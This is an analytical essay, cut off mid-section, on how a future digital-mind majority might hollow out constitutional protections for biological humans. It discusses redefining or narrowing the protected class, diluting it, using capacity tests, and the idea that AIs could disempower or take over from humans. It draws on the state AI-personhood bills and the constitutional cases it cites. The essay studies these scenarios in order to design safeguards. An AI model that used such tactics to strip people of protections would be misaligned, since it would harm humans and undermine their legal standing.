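# How a digital majority could manipulate the legal class of protected humans, and which safeguards resist it

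## What would a clause protecting biological humans do, and why might it be needed?

A human-protection clause is a constitutional provision that gives biological humans rights, shares or vetoes that the majority may not remove by ordinary law. It is meant for a possible future society in which minds that run on computers far outnumber biological humans and hold most of the votes or most of the power. No constitution contains such a clause today, and no such society exists. Claims about how a digital majority would treat humans, or how well a clause would hold up under one, are therefore based on analogy, drawing on work on digital minds, constitutional and company law, the record of real minorities, and mathematics about groups that admit new members.

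This society would include biological humans, digital minds, hybrids and engineered beings. A digital mind is any mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might build one from scratch, or they might make an upload by copying the structure of a particular person's brain. An upload would remember that person's childhood and might expect to keep their citizenship. A hybrid thinks partly with biological tissue and partly with machinery, such as a stroke patient whose implant does the work of the damaged region. An engineered being is at least partly biological, but somebody designed it instead of conceiving it in the ordinary way. Lawyers would easily agree that an AI built from scratch is not a biological human and that an unmodified person is, but they could argue for a long time about uploads, hybrids and engineered beings.

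### Copying, voting and basic income

Digital minds could become a majority quickly because software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that once a digital mind is running, anyone with spare hardware can run an exact copy of it. The copy is fully formed immediately, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, so the population can grow exponentially until it meets some other limit. Changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A thousand digital minds that doubled in number every month would pass eight billion, roughly today's human population, in just under two years.

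Expert opinion gives the scenario some weight. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. The median respondent put the chance that digital minds (here, computer systems capable of subjective experience) are possible at 90%, and the chance that somebody creates them by 2040 at 40%. Respondents were then asked to assume that the first one arrives by 2040 and is a machine-learning system. Their median estimates were that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two and a billion after five. Welfare capacity means how much good or harm can come to a being, so a few very large minds might match a billion ordinary ones, and the forecast is not a headcount. Opinions varied widely. The mean estimate for reaching the billion mark was 89 years, even without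 the people who answered "never", and the sample probably leans towards those who take digital minds seriously. Respondents said that shortages of computing power and energy, public opposition and government limits on production, among other things, could slow this growth.

Equal voting works badly for such a population. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) observe in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" presupposes that officials can count persons and that each person remains a single individual over time. It is unclear how many votes a mind should get if it can split into duplicates before an election and merge them afterwards. Alexander and Caviola (2026) warn in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters. In a district of 100,000 human voters, anyone who could pay for 100,001 loyal copies would win every election.

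In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once somebody can manufacture dependable supporters for any cause, a society has to restrict the manufacture or give up strictly equal voting. Their earlier paper sketches one change to the voting rule: a person who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. If someone made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote, so the group would have no more voting power than the original person had. It is less clear how the rule would apply to minds made by a company, since a company has no vote to divide.

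An equal basic income has a similar problem. Suppose a government has enough money to keep ten billion humans at subsistence, and divides it equally among all residents. If the only residents are eight billion humans, each gets enough to live on. If 92 billion digital minds are added, each resident gets a tenth of what a human needs to survive. The digital minds could still live well, if Shulman and Bostrom are right that a digital mind will probably cost far less to maintain than a human body. Dividing the money by how much good it does would leave humans even worse off, because the amount that keeps a human alive for one more day might support a digital mind for a year.

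A critical commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, finds little evidence for that gap in costs and also doubts that fairness requires equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people call that unfair to everyone else. Humans could receive a higher income on the same ground. This seems right about fairness, but the money would still be limited. After the eight billion humans in the example receive their full subsistence, the remainder would support only another two billion humans, or 200 billion digital minds if each costs a hundredth as much. Bostrom and Shulman therefore hold that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas a purely human society could postpone such limits for a very long time. If digital minds have equal votes, the legislature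 that decides how much extra a human needs would also answer to an electorate of mostly digital minds.

### How much would humans keep?

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and what they call super-beneficiaries, minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human can:

- policy A gives humans 100%;
- policy B gives the super-beneficiaries 100%;
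- policy C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

Someone who cares only about the total amount of well-being would rank B highest and consider C about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human point of view, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90% as good because an economy of digital workers would be enormous. If it grew 10,000-fold, 0.01% of it would equal today's whole economy, and they expect growth well beyond that. Before anyone knows who will end up in control, both sides therefore have a reason to give up some chance of taking everything for a better chance of C.

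The 90% figure is the weak point. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper never derives it. The reasoning is presumably that extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich. But Bostrom had acknowledged in an older paper that future humans might find expensive new ways to reach very high well-being, in which case the missing 99.99% would matter a lot.

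The 2023 paper repeats the comparison and adds three possible minimums for humans, each with a weaker case than the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that incumbent humanity, the humans already here, should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%. For eight billion people, the second minimum comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what policy C allows, while 10% is a thousand times what policy C allows.

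Bostrom and Shulman offer all this "very tentatively", as ideas for further discussion, and say they are not ready to endorse the propositions with confidence. The 2020 paper defends a protected position for humans as a practical compromise under moral uncertainty, whether or not it is the best arrangement under the correct moral theory. A stronger claim would be hard to reconcile with their proposal that minds alike in function and experience have the same moral status whatever their material or origin.

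Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a good split between humans and digital minds than to maintain one. Humans would have to keep their share indefinitely while machines outnumber and outpace them. They suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want the arrangement to last, and the later paper also suggests building AIs to enforce agreements. A constitutional clause is a more familiar way to protect the human share.

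### The dispute over digital minds in 2026

All of this assumes that digital minds have some claim to votes and incomes, which people sharply dispute in 2026. American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and some legislators want to make sure it never does. Alexander and Caviola count bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022; Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement, which these declarations lack. Scientists may never reach such agreement about AI consciousness. Naaman and Pasquale argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (2026) that tests alone cannot establish whether an AI is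 conscious, because somebody always has to interpret the result.

Philosophers disagree about which property makes a being a person. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) hold that a natural person needs a unified consciousness that endures over time, that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that almost any rights for AI would lead towards human disempowerment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good is a person whether or not it feels anything, though they think no current AI qualifies. On voting, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's and who would therefore seem to have an adult's interest in political participation.

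Other writers argue from safety. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law humans and advanced AIs would each do best by disabling the other, and that granting AIs some rights could reduce the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights would make a takeover easier. A clause protecting humans would be most clearly useful if digital minds gained the right to vote. It might be needed even if they did not, since digital minds that ran most firms and ministries would still hold a great deal of power.

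### What a clause could protect

Four kinds of protection are worth separating, because they would fail in different ways.

Personal rights, such as a right not to be killed, confined or altered, belong to each human individually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a ban on simulating any living person without consent, which would fit this category. Protecting humans in this way need not deny rights to others. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require a switch that suspends them reversibly, because courts already know how to balance one party's rights against another's safety.

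A share of resources would be a fixed fraction of land, revenue or energy, such as the 0.01% or the 10% above, or an income that must never fall below human subsistence. Seats or vetoes would guarantee humans representation in a legislature, or give them their own chamber that could block laws affecting them. Reserved places would be territory, towns or institutions that only members of the class may live in or use. If these places were extensive enough, they would raise a question that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open, which is whether humans and artificial persons would live under one constitution or deal with each other more as separate peoples do.

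The four protections depend on one another. A right to life is little help to someone who cannot buy food, and a share of revenue is safe only while someone can stop the legislature from redefining "revenue".

### Entrenchment and the definition of the class

These protections would mean little in an ordinary statute, because the digital majority could repeal it. They would need to be entrenched, which means making them harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. The usual method is to require a larger majority for amendments, but this protects a small minority poorly. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, a united minority can block it only with more than a third. Eight billion humans among 800 billion voters would be 1% of the electorate, so digital votes alone could pass an amendment even with a 95% threshold. Continued copying of digital minds would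 shrink the human share further. A clause protecting humans would therefore have to require their separate consent to any change, or forbid change altogether.

Either way, the constitution needs to define its beneficiaries. A judge cannot enforce a right to life without knowing whether the plaintiff has it, a treasury cannot pay out shares without a list of payees, and a separate vote needs a roll of voters. Legislators have already begun to define who is excluded. Tennessee's SB 837, which passed the state House by 93 votes to 2, excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Such wording would be hard to apply to an upload, which is software but may also be somebody who used to be a natural person. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a human can survive as a brain emulation.

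Entrenching the clause protects its text, but may not protect the meaning of "human" if an ordinary statute or a court defines the word. A hostile majority could then narrow or widen the definition.

Narrowing means changing or applying the definition so that it excludes people who were in the protected class. Suppose the clause covers "persons who think with a human brain", and a court rules that the stroke patient with the implant no longer qualifies because the implant now handles half of her memory and planning. She loses her protection immediately, although the wording of the clause hasn't changed. She is a marginal human, meaning someone whom a plausible definition of the class would leave out.

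Dilution means admitting so many new members that the protection is worth little to the original ones. Suppose the clause sets aside 1% of public revenue for eight billion humans to share equally, and the legislature then declares that uploads are human. If 792 billion uploads join the class, each original member's payment falls to a hundredth of what it was, even though the fund is the same size and no original member has been removed. The uploads would also cast 99% of the ballots in any separate vote of "humans".

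## Why would a majority change the definition instead of repealing or ignoring the clause?

Suppose a digital majority no longer wants to pay humans 1% of public revenue. It could ignore the clause, repeal it, or change who counts as human. Any of these could end the payments, but some would be much harder for the majority than others.

The treasury could ignore the clause by stopping payments and disregarding any court that ordered it to resume them. This is quick and requires no vote. But digital minds would probably rely on the same constitution for their own rights, for example against deletion or unauthorised copying, and a government that openly defies one guarantee gives everyone reason to doubt the rest. Ignoring the clause therefore suits a ruler powerful enough not to need anyone's trust. Governments that did need trust have sometimes ignored the law anyway. In 1832 the US Supreme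 Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia kept enforcing them, and the federal government expelled most of the Cherokee a few years later. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) argues that the removal policy also harmed Americans, because other tribes had less reason to believe US offers and the wars with them grew worse.

Repeal is open and lawful, and it settles the question for later courts. But if the clause requires humans' separate consent, the majority has to persuade or pay them. If the constitution forbids any amendment of the clause, the majority would have to replace the whole document and renegotiate everything else in it. Repeal makes most sense when humans would consent for little money. Suppose the fund pays each human $1,000 a year, and the majority offers each of them $10,000 in cash if the repeal passes. The offer is worth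 less than payments that would otherwise continue for generations, but people in debt might accept it, and just over half of the human voters would be enough.

The majority can redefine the class without changing the clause by passing a statute or obtaining a court ruling on what "human" means. It faces lawsuits and delay, and a court may reject the new definition or a later court may overturn it. But the majority never has to announce that humans have lost their rights, and the constitution keeps its authority for everyone else. This is the best choice for a majority that needs the constitution and cannot get humans to give up the clause.

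### Would digital minds keep the law?

The choice depends heavily on how much the majority values legal order. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that humans should worry less about whether future robots share their values than about whether both sides can accept the same law. He compares humans in a robot economy to people choosing a country to retire in, who have few skills to sell and so care mainly about whether the locals respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on what they own, even among vastly more capable robots, if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans.

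He says little about why robots would keep to such a law. Katja Grace suggests a possible reason in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority without alerting the rest, and the people they approach risk punishment if they keep quiet. Even successful conspirators would have reason to worry afterwards, because they would belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. Neither deterrent depends on empathy, so both could work on AIs.

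Assadi makes a similar case using Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war against them. He thinks the main reason they don't is that taking everything from Alaskans would destroy confidence in property everywhere. AIs would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even after human labour lost all its value.

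A rough calculation shows how strong this deterrent could be. If humans own 1% of all wealth and digital minds seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each digital mind becomes about 1% richer. If the precedent also raises each one's chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, the expected loss exceeds the gain. A smaller human share would be safer because digital minds would gain less by taking it. If humans owned 0.01%, an added risk of one in 10,000 would cancel the gain.

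A majority can take property without breaking any law. A digital electorate could tax land at a rate that only owners with a digital worker's income could afford, so humans would have to sell. Owners of other kinds of property might feel little threatened by a land tax. A well-drafted clause would exempt humans from the tax or guarantee them an income, which would give the majority a motive to dispute who is human.

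In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade can give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and war would end the dealing, so both sides have more to gain from peace. They doubt that a bare promise of protection would achieve as much, because humans could not credibly promise to leave AIs switched on as AIs became more capable, and because one side's gain from such a promise is mostly the other's loss. The same doubt applies if a digital majority promises humans a share of revenue, since the majority gives something up every year and may get little in return.

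Salib and Goldstein's solution also requires humans to have something to sell. They expect humans to keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AIs become better at every task. That would make some trade worthwhile, but the wages might not cover food. Assadi avoids this requirement by supposing that humans live entirely off their property.

The opposing view is that law has protected people because states needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and that even a dictatorship needs human police, who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens. If AIs generated most of the tax revenue and ran the security forces, a government would lose little by withdrawing civil liberties. Elections might continue but have less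 and less effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI systems might draft and interpret laws too complex for humans to follow. Most humans might then miss a change to a legal definition.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI output, uses the same comparison but describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers pay for extensive public services but allow citizens little political power. Both are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence. Humans might live that way for a long time, but only if their rulers chose to keep paying for it.

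### When redefinition is the main danger

Hanson and Kulveit's group could both be partly right, because digital minds might need courts and contracts among themselves and still have no use for humans. Hanson's argument covers only laws that robots also use among themselves, such as a general rule against theft, so it doesn't cover a special share or veto for biological humans, which no digital mind will ever claim. Hanson also allows for an exception in democracies, where people might reasonably worry that a large number of newcomers would vote to overturn the law under which they prosper.

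Grace also expects some quiet losses. "It's not hard to subtly steal from minorities under the guise of justice", she writes, although she thinks it is harder to give up that guise altogether. Changing the definition lets the majority keep the appearance of justice. If a court decides that ten thousand people with brain implants were never in the protected class, no digital mind has to conclude that its own property is at risk. The majority gains little from excluding so few people, but it may add almost no risk to itself, and it can do it again.

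Redefinition is therefore most dangerous when the majority needs law for its own affairs, cares little about humans, cannot buy their consent cheaply, and has some control over whoever decides who is human. A benevolent majority would leave the clause alone or change the definition in good faith. A single superintelligence that held all the power would not need to pretend to obey the clause, and Assadi accepts that his argument fails in that case. He says it might also fail if AIs coordinate far better than humans or agree to respect only one another's property. Redefinition might also be less useful to the majority if AIs built to enforce the constitution refused to apply a sham definition.

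The clause might even help the majority to organise. Grace warns against creating an obvious line in society at which the law could stop applying. Members of the majority would expect one another to join an attack on the people beyond the line, so each would fear punishment less. She thinks humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with the same laws for everyone. But a human-protection clause has to draw a line to specify whom it protects. A blurrier line would make an open attack harder to organise, but it would also give the majority more borderline cases to argue about.

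### Why the definition is the weak point

Isaac Asimov explored this problem in fiction. His robots obey three laws built into their brains, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The robots cannot repeal these laws, but how they apply them depends partly on what they understand by "human". In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have taught their robots that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human. The robots can then attack visitors from other planets without breaking the First Law. In the short story *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974), a manufacturer asks a robot to work out which humans most deserve obedience. It discusses the question with a second robot, and they decide to judge by character and intellect, regardless of bodily form. They conclude that they are human beings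 themselves, and more deserving than the others.

An entrenched clause has the same weakness, because humans might hold a veto over every amendment and still lose their protection through a regulation that one minister signed. A parliament could pass an act by simple majority that says who may draw on the human fund. A health ministry could set by regulation how much of a person's brain must be biological, and a clerk could then reject an application. Judges can overturn such decisions, and some courts refuse to accept a state's own labels. But the majority may have appointed the judges, and a new definition can look like a harmless clarification.

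In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), David Landau studied comparable manoeuvres by human politicians. He defines the term as using the tools of constitutional change to make a state significantly less democratic, and Hungary is one of his main examples. The Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote in 2010 and two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. The constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the rules for drafting a new one, but two-thirds could amend that requirement too. Fidesz removed the requirement and adopted a new constitution the next year without opposition support.

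Bolivia is a closer analogy to redefinition. Its constitution allowed presidents one consecutive re-election, and voters narrowly refused to relax the limit in a 2016 referendum. In 2017 the constitutional tribunal held that the limit violated politicians' human right to stand for office, and President Evo Morales ran again in 2019 even though the limit was still in the text. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the tribunal's view of that right in 2021, too late to affect the election.

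Other scholars would restrain a majority even when it follows the amendment procedure correctly. Richard Albert, in *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment* (2018), distinguishes changes that repair or continue a constitution from changes that remove one of its basic rights, structures or commitments. By default, he would require the second kind to follow the procedure that the founders used to adopt the constitution. Yaniv Roznai argues in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that because the people delegate the power to amend, nobody may use it to destroy the constitution it comes from.

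An amendment that defined "human" as "any being that pays tax" would probably fail both tests, since it would give the humans' protections to the digital majority. But both theories mainly concern formal amendments. If the majority used a statute or a clerk's decision instead, a judge would first have to recognise that this small step in effect amended the constitution.

### State laws on AI personhood

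American legislators already use ordinary statutes to decide who is a person. Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) shows that Idaho's 2022 law is two sentences long and sits in the part of the state code on civil court proceedings. The law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and keeps it for corporations and other bodies that Idaho already recognised.

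The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) goes further. It defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* and forbids courts, agencies and the Legislature itself from recognising AI as a legal person. A later Legislature could still repeal the ban by an ordinary vote. The statute defines "body of water" but not "artificial intelligence", so a judge would have to decide whether an upload counts as AI. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a Utah court to declare the law vague and unconstitutional. The case was pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

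Liebman concludes from the Idaho and Utah laws in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that "person" has no stable legal meaning, and that politicians use the word to fight over whose interests should count. Utah's sponsor said his bill identified personhood as a human being, "and that's it", but corporations in Utah are still legal persons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Utah's code also gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as people who have been born.

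These definitions can change substantially before they become law. Liebman found that North Dakota's legislators removed a ban on AI personhood from their 2023 bill and enacted only a general definition of "person", though the state often appears on lists of those with a ban. Tennessee's bill originally defined "human being", "life" and "natural person" as well as "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. FastDemocracy summarises the version that became law on 28 April 2026 as excluding AI, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person".

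Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories, and The Regulatory Review reports that legislators in most of these states never debated AI consciousness on its own terms. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar proposal in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). These laws are legally no more permanent than any other statute, although The Regulatory Review objects that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date.

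The bill before the Ohio General Assembly shows how a definition could deprive someone of property. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which seems to include uploads. It also bars AI systems from owning property and assigns any assets associated with them to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. If that applied to uploads, a woman who owned a house in Columbus before she was uploaded might lose it to the company that runs her server.

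Oklahoma's bill comes closest to the method a digital majority might use. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) says the bill would rule out AI personhood under both the state's laws and its constitution. The House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, and LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. Legislators would be using an ordinary bill to tell officials how to read "person" in the constitution. A court could disagree with that reading, but officials would probably follow the statute until somebody sued.

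## How can marginal humans be ruled out of the class?

Legislators can use a bill like Oklahoma's to exclude machines from the legal meaning of "person". A digital majority could use the same kind of statute to exclude humans. It would probably start with marginal humans, because many voters would already be unsure how to classify them.

### People at the margin

Boyle (2011), in *Endowed by Their Creator*, recalls presenting a draft to a group of jurists, several of whom wanted to reserve constitutional personhood for "living, breathing human beings, born of a man and a woman". The jurists became less sure when they heard that this definition would exclude human clones and a genetically engineered child who carried DNA from both partners in a gay couple. A court might also doubt that somebody gestated in an artificial womb was "born". People in cryonic storage, whose bodies a company has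 frozen in the hope that future doctors can revive them, are legally dead today, so they might not count as "living".

In *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus*, Jaynes (2021) tries out a definition of a "natural" human, mainly to show how hard it is to write one. The definition requires naturally formed genes, which would exclude the gene-edited children born in China since 2018. It also excludes anyone who needs computerised help to function, which immediately raises the problem of heart patients with pacemakers.

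People with brain implants are even harder to classify. In *Not Quite Like Us*, Gervais (2023) writes that an Alzheimer's patient with a memory chip remains human, but that built-in AI devices could at some point change someone's "humanness" in law. He imagines a soldier with machine parts who claims protection under the Geneva Conventions. An artificial leg makes little difference to the claim, but a device tied closely to the soldier's thinking might matter more.

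People with severe cognitive disabilities and long-term unconscious patients have no unusual parts or origins, so a definition of the class would exclude them only if it required an ability, such as reasoning or consciousness.

Whoever chooses how to measure a legal threshold can exclude marginal humans without changing the threshold itself. Suppose the clause protects "biological humans", and a statute defines them as people whose biological tissue does at least half of their thinking. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so if a woman's implant uses one watt, her biological tissue does 95% of her thinking when officials measure by energy. If they count decisions instead, and the implant makes six out of every ten, her biological share is 40% and she falls outside the class.

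### Six ways to tighten the rule

The majority could raise the threshold. If it goes from 50% to 60%, every hybrid who scores between the two figures loses protection, and a minister could describe the change as a correction based on better brain scans. A fixed threshold can also exclude more people as technology changes. If a software update lets an implant take over more of its user's planning, the user's score might drop from 52% to 48%, which would end their protection under a 50% threshold.

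A legislature could rule out marginal humans by adding a capacity test, such as a requirement that members be able to make plans. A court might also read such a test into the existing rule. An unconscious patient may do no thinking, so a rule based on half of a person's thinking would have nothing to measure, and a judge could conclude that the statute covers only people who think. Doctors can misjudge who is thinking. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien et al., 2024) found that 60 of 241 patients who made no visible response to spoken commands responded with detectable brain activity.

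Shifting the burden of proof can exclude people who meet the rule. Boyle observes that the law presumes anyone it recognises as human to be a person, without requiring them to show that they can speak, think or feel. A statute could reverse this presumption for hybrids and make each one prove a score above 50%. If the scan has a margin of error of ten percentage points and the ministry demands certainty, a hybrid who scores 55% fails. The real threshold is then 60%, although the statute still sets it at 50%.

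Periodic renewal can also shrink the class. Suppose members must renew their status every five years, and 3% of those remaining miss each deadline and never get back in. After ten renewals, about 26% of the original members will have lost their status, even if all of them still qualified. Unconscious patients and people in cryonic storage would need someone else to renew for them.

A descent rule can also shrink the class over generations without taking status from any living member. Suppose a child joins the class only if both parents belong to it. If 90% of biological people and hybrids belong now, and members and non-members choose partners without regard to status and have equally large families, 81% of the next generation will belong. The share falls to 66%, 43% and 19% over the following three generations. If one parent were enough, the share would rise from 90% to 99% in one generation.

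The last method is to pay or press people to leave the class. A government could offer free memory implants that bring users down to 45%, or employers could demand them. Buying humans' consent to repeal would require a vote of the whole class, but individuals can give up their status one at a time, and their children may lose it too. Canada once made First Nations people give up their legal status to vote in federal elections. According to paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026), a bill now before Parliament was originally meant to restore status to about 3,500 people whose ancestors lost it under such rules.

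### Ten small cuts

Suppose the class starts with eight billion members, and each of ten successive changes removes a tenth of those still in it. The first change removes 800 million people and the tenth about 310 million. Each change leaves 90% of the current members in the class, but after all ten only 2.8 billion remain, or 35% of the original class (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349). Smaller cuts can have the same effect over more steps, since 105 cuts of 1% also leave about 35%.

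If nobody could predict who would be cut, each member would have a 65% chance of losing protection over ten cuts, and a good reason to fight the first. But when the majority raises a threshold, people know roughly how close they are to losing protection. A woman without an implant scores 100% on biological tissue, so she has little to fear from a higher minimum. She might even profit if the class shares a fund of fixed size, because each remaining member would receive almost 2.9 times as much after ten cuts. Critics say that casino income has encouraged some American tribes to disenrol members in a similar way.

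*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) gives other reasons why those spared may not resist. It defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later do something you oppose. Voters have little time for politics, so they tend to ignore small changes or defer to experts about them. People who object loudly to a minor rule may look like extremists, and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. All of this would make people less likely to resist an increase from 50% to 52% in a technical regulation.

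An early step can also make a later one easier. In Volokh's example, the police could use a gun register to decide whose homes to search if the government later banned guns. Similarly, officials might set up a register of brain implants to recall faulty devices, then use it to identify people to exclude.

A shrinking group loses votes as well. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. The legislature then requires costly safety classes, which many existing owners accept because the requirement doesn't affect them. Over time gun owners fall to 40% of voters, and 53% of voters now support the ban even though nobody has changed their mind.

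Excluding people from a protected class would have a more direct effect, because they would immediately lose their votes in it. Suppose 100 members vote on a strict new threshold. All 30 hybrids oppose it, as do 21 of the 70 people without implants, so it fails by 51 to 49. If a regulation first removes the ten hybrids with the heaviest implants, the same proposal passes by 49 to 41. The other 20 hybrids would therefore be wise to oppose the regulation, even though it doesn't exclude them.

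Volokh thinks such slopes are unlikely when voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and have "single-peaked" preferences, meaning each voter has a favourite position and likes alternatives less the further they are from it. Someone who wants a threshold of 50% would then oppose 70% just as firmly after the threshold had risen to 60%. This protection lasts only while the same people can vote. A constitutional limit can also stop a slope, though Volokh suggests that it makes people more willing to accept small restrictions, because they trust the courts to block large ones. Equality rules are less dependable, because once a legislature has excluded unconscious patients, a court might decide that keeping people with advanced dementia in the class is arbitrary.

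Volokh relies mostly on hypothetical cases. He lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation but considers only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier to carry out. A register of implants may therefore be more dangerous to a human-protection clause than public indifference.

### The argument from marginal cases

A capacity test would exclude some humans even if an honest official applied it. Boyle considers the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. He notes that babies, people in comas and some people with severe autism might fail it.

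Any ability demanding enough to exclude all animals, such as language or moral reasoning, also excludes some humans. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. An easier test, such as the ability to feel pain, admits many animals and still leaves out some unconscious patients. Anyone who wants to protect every human and no animal therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on individual abilities.

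Digital minds make the problem worse. Most humans can reason better than any chimpanzee, so a reasoning test can exclude chimpanzees and still include most humans. But if digital minds reason better than all humans, a test hard enough to exclude them would exclude every human too. A consciousness test might separate humans from digital minds if digital minds turned out not to be conscious, but it would also exclude permanently unconscious patients.

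Peter Singer made the argument famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He asks whether scientists who experiment on animals would use an orphaned human infant with severe, irreversible brain damage, whose mental abilities were no greater than the animals'. If they would not, he thinks they are favouring their own species without good reason. Singer wants people to treat animals better, but treating the infant worse would also remove the inconsistency. He has himself defended allowing parents to end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. A digital majority could borrow his premise and argue that a human who cannot reason has no better claim to special protection than an animal.

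Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that social relationships can ground moral status. She compares being human to belonging to a family, where parents owe their child care whether or not the child can pass a test. She also objects that philosophers who compare disabled people with animals often know little about the people they describe. Her account protects disabled humans well as long as other humans control the law. A digital majority might not feel the relationship, or might claim that its own members also belong to human families.

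In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Shelly Kagan suggests that it may matter whether a being could have been a person, even if it is not one and never will be. A woman who suffered brain damage at birth could have become a person if the delivery had gone well, but a dog could not have. Kagan calls this middle position modal personism, and allows that those who merely could have been persons may have a lower status than actual persons. It is hard to decide what "could have been" should mean in a legal definition. A hostile court might rule that someone with a genetic condition present from conception could not have been a person, because a healthy baby would have been somebody else. It might also rule that an unfinished AI could have been a person with a little more training.

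A definition based on species would avoid these questions for disabled and unconscious people, but it would not settle how much gene editing or machinery a human can have. Boyle warns that percentages of shared DNA don't help much, because tiny genetic differences can have enormous effects. The class could also be defined by descent, a method governments have long used.

### Hawaii's one-half rule

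The Hawaiian Homes Commission Act of 1921 set aside about 200,000 acres for Native Hawaiians, who could lease plots for 99 years at a dollar a year. Its chief sponsor, Prince Jonah Kūhiō Kalanianaʻole, Hawaii's delegate to Congress, wanted to reverse his people's loss of land and decline in population. Ka Wai Ola's *Designed to Divide* describes how 1/32 Hawaiian ancestry began as a hypothetical example and later became the proposed standard. Plantation and ranch owners, who wanted to keep using the land, sent representatives to Washington to press for limiting eligibility to "full-blood" Hawaiians. Congress settled on requiring "not less than one-half part of the blood" of the islands' earlier inhabitants.

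The choice of fraction matters most to later generations. If a woman with only Hawaiian ancestors has a child with a man who has none, the child is half Hawaiian. If her descendants also have children with non-Hawaiians, her grandchildren are a quarter Hawaiian and cannot apply for a lease. Under the 1/32 rule, those grandchildren and the three generations after them would have qualified.

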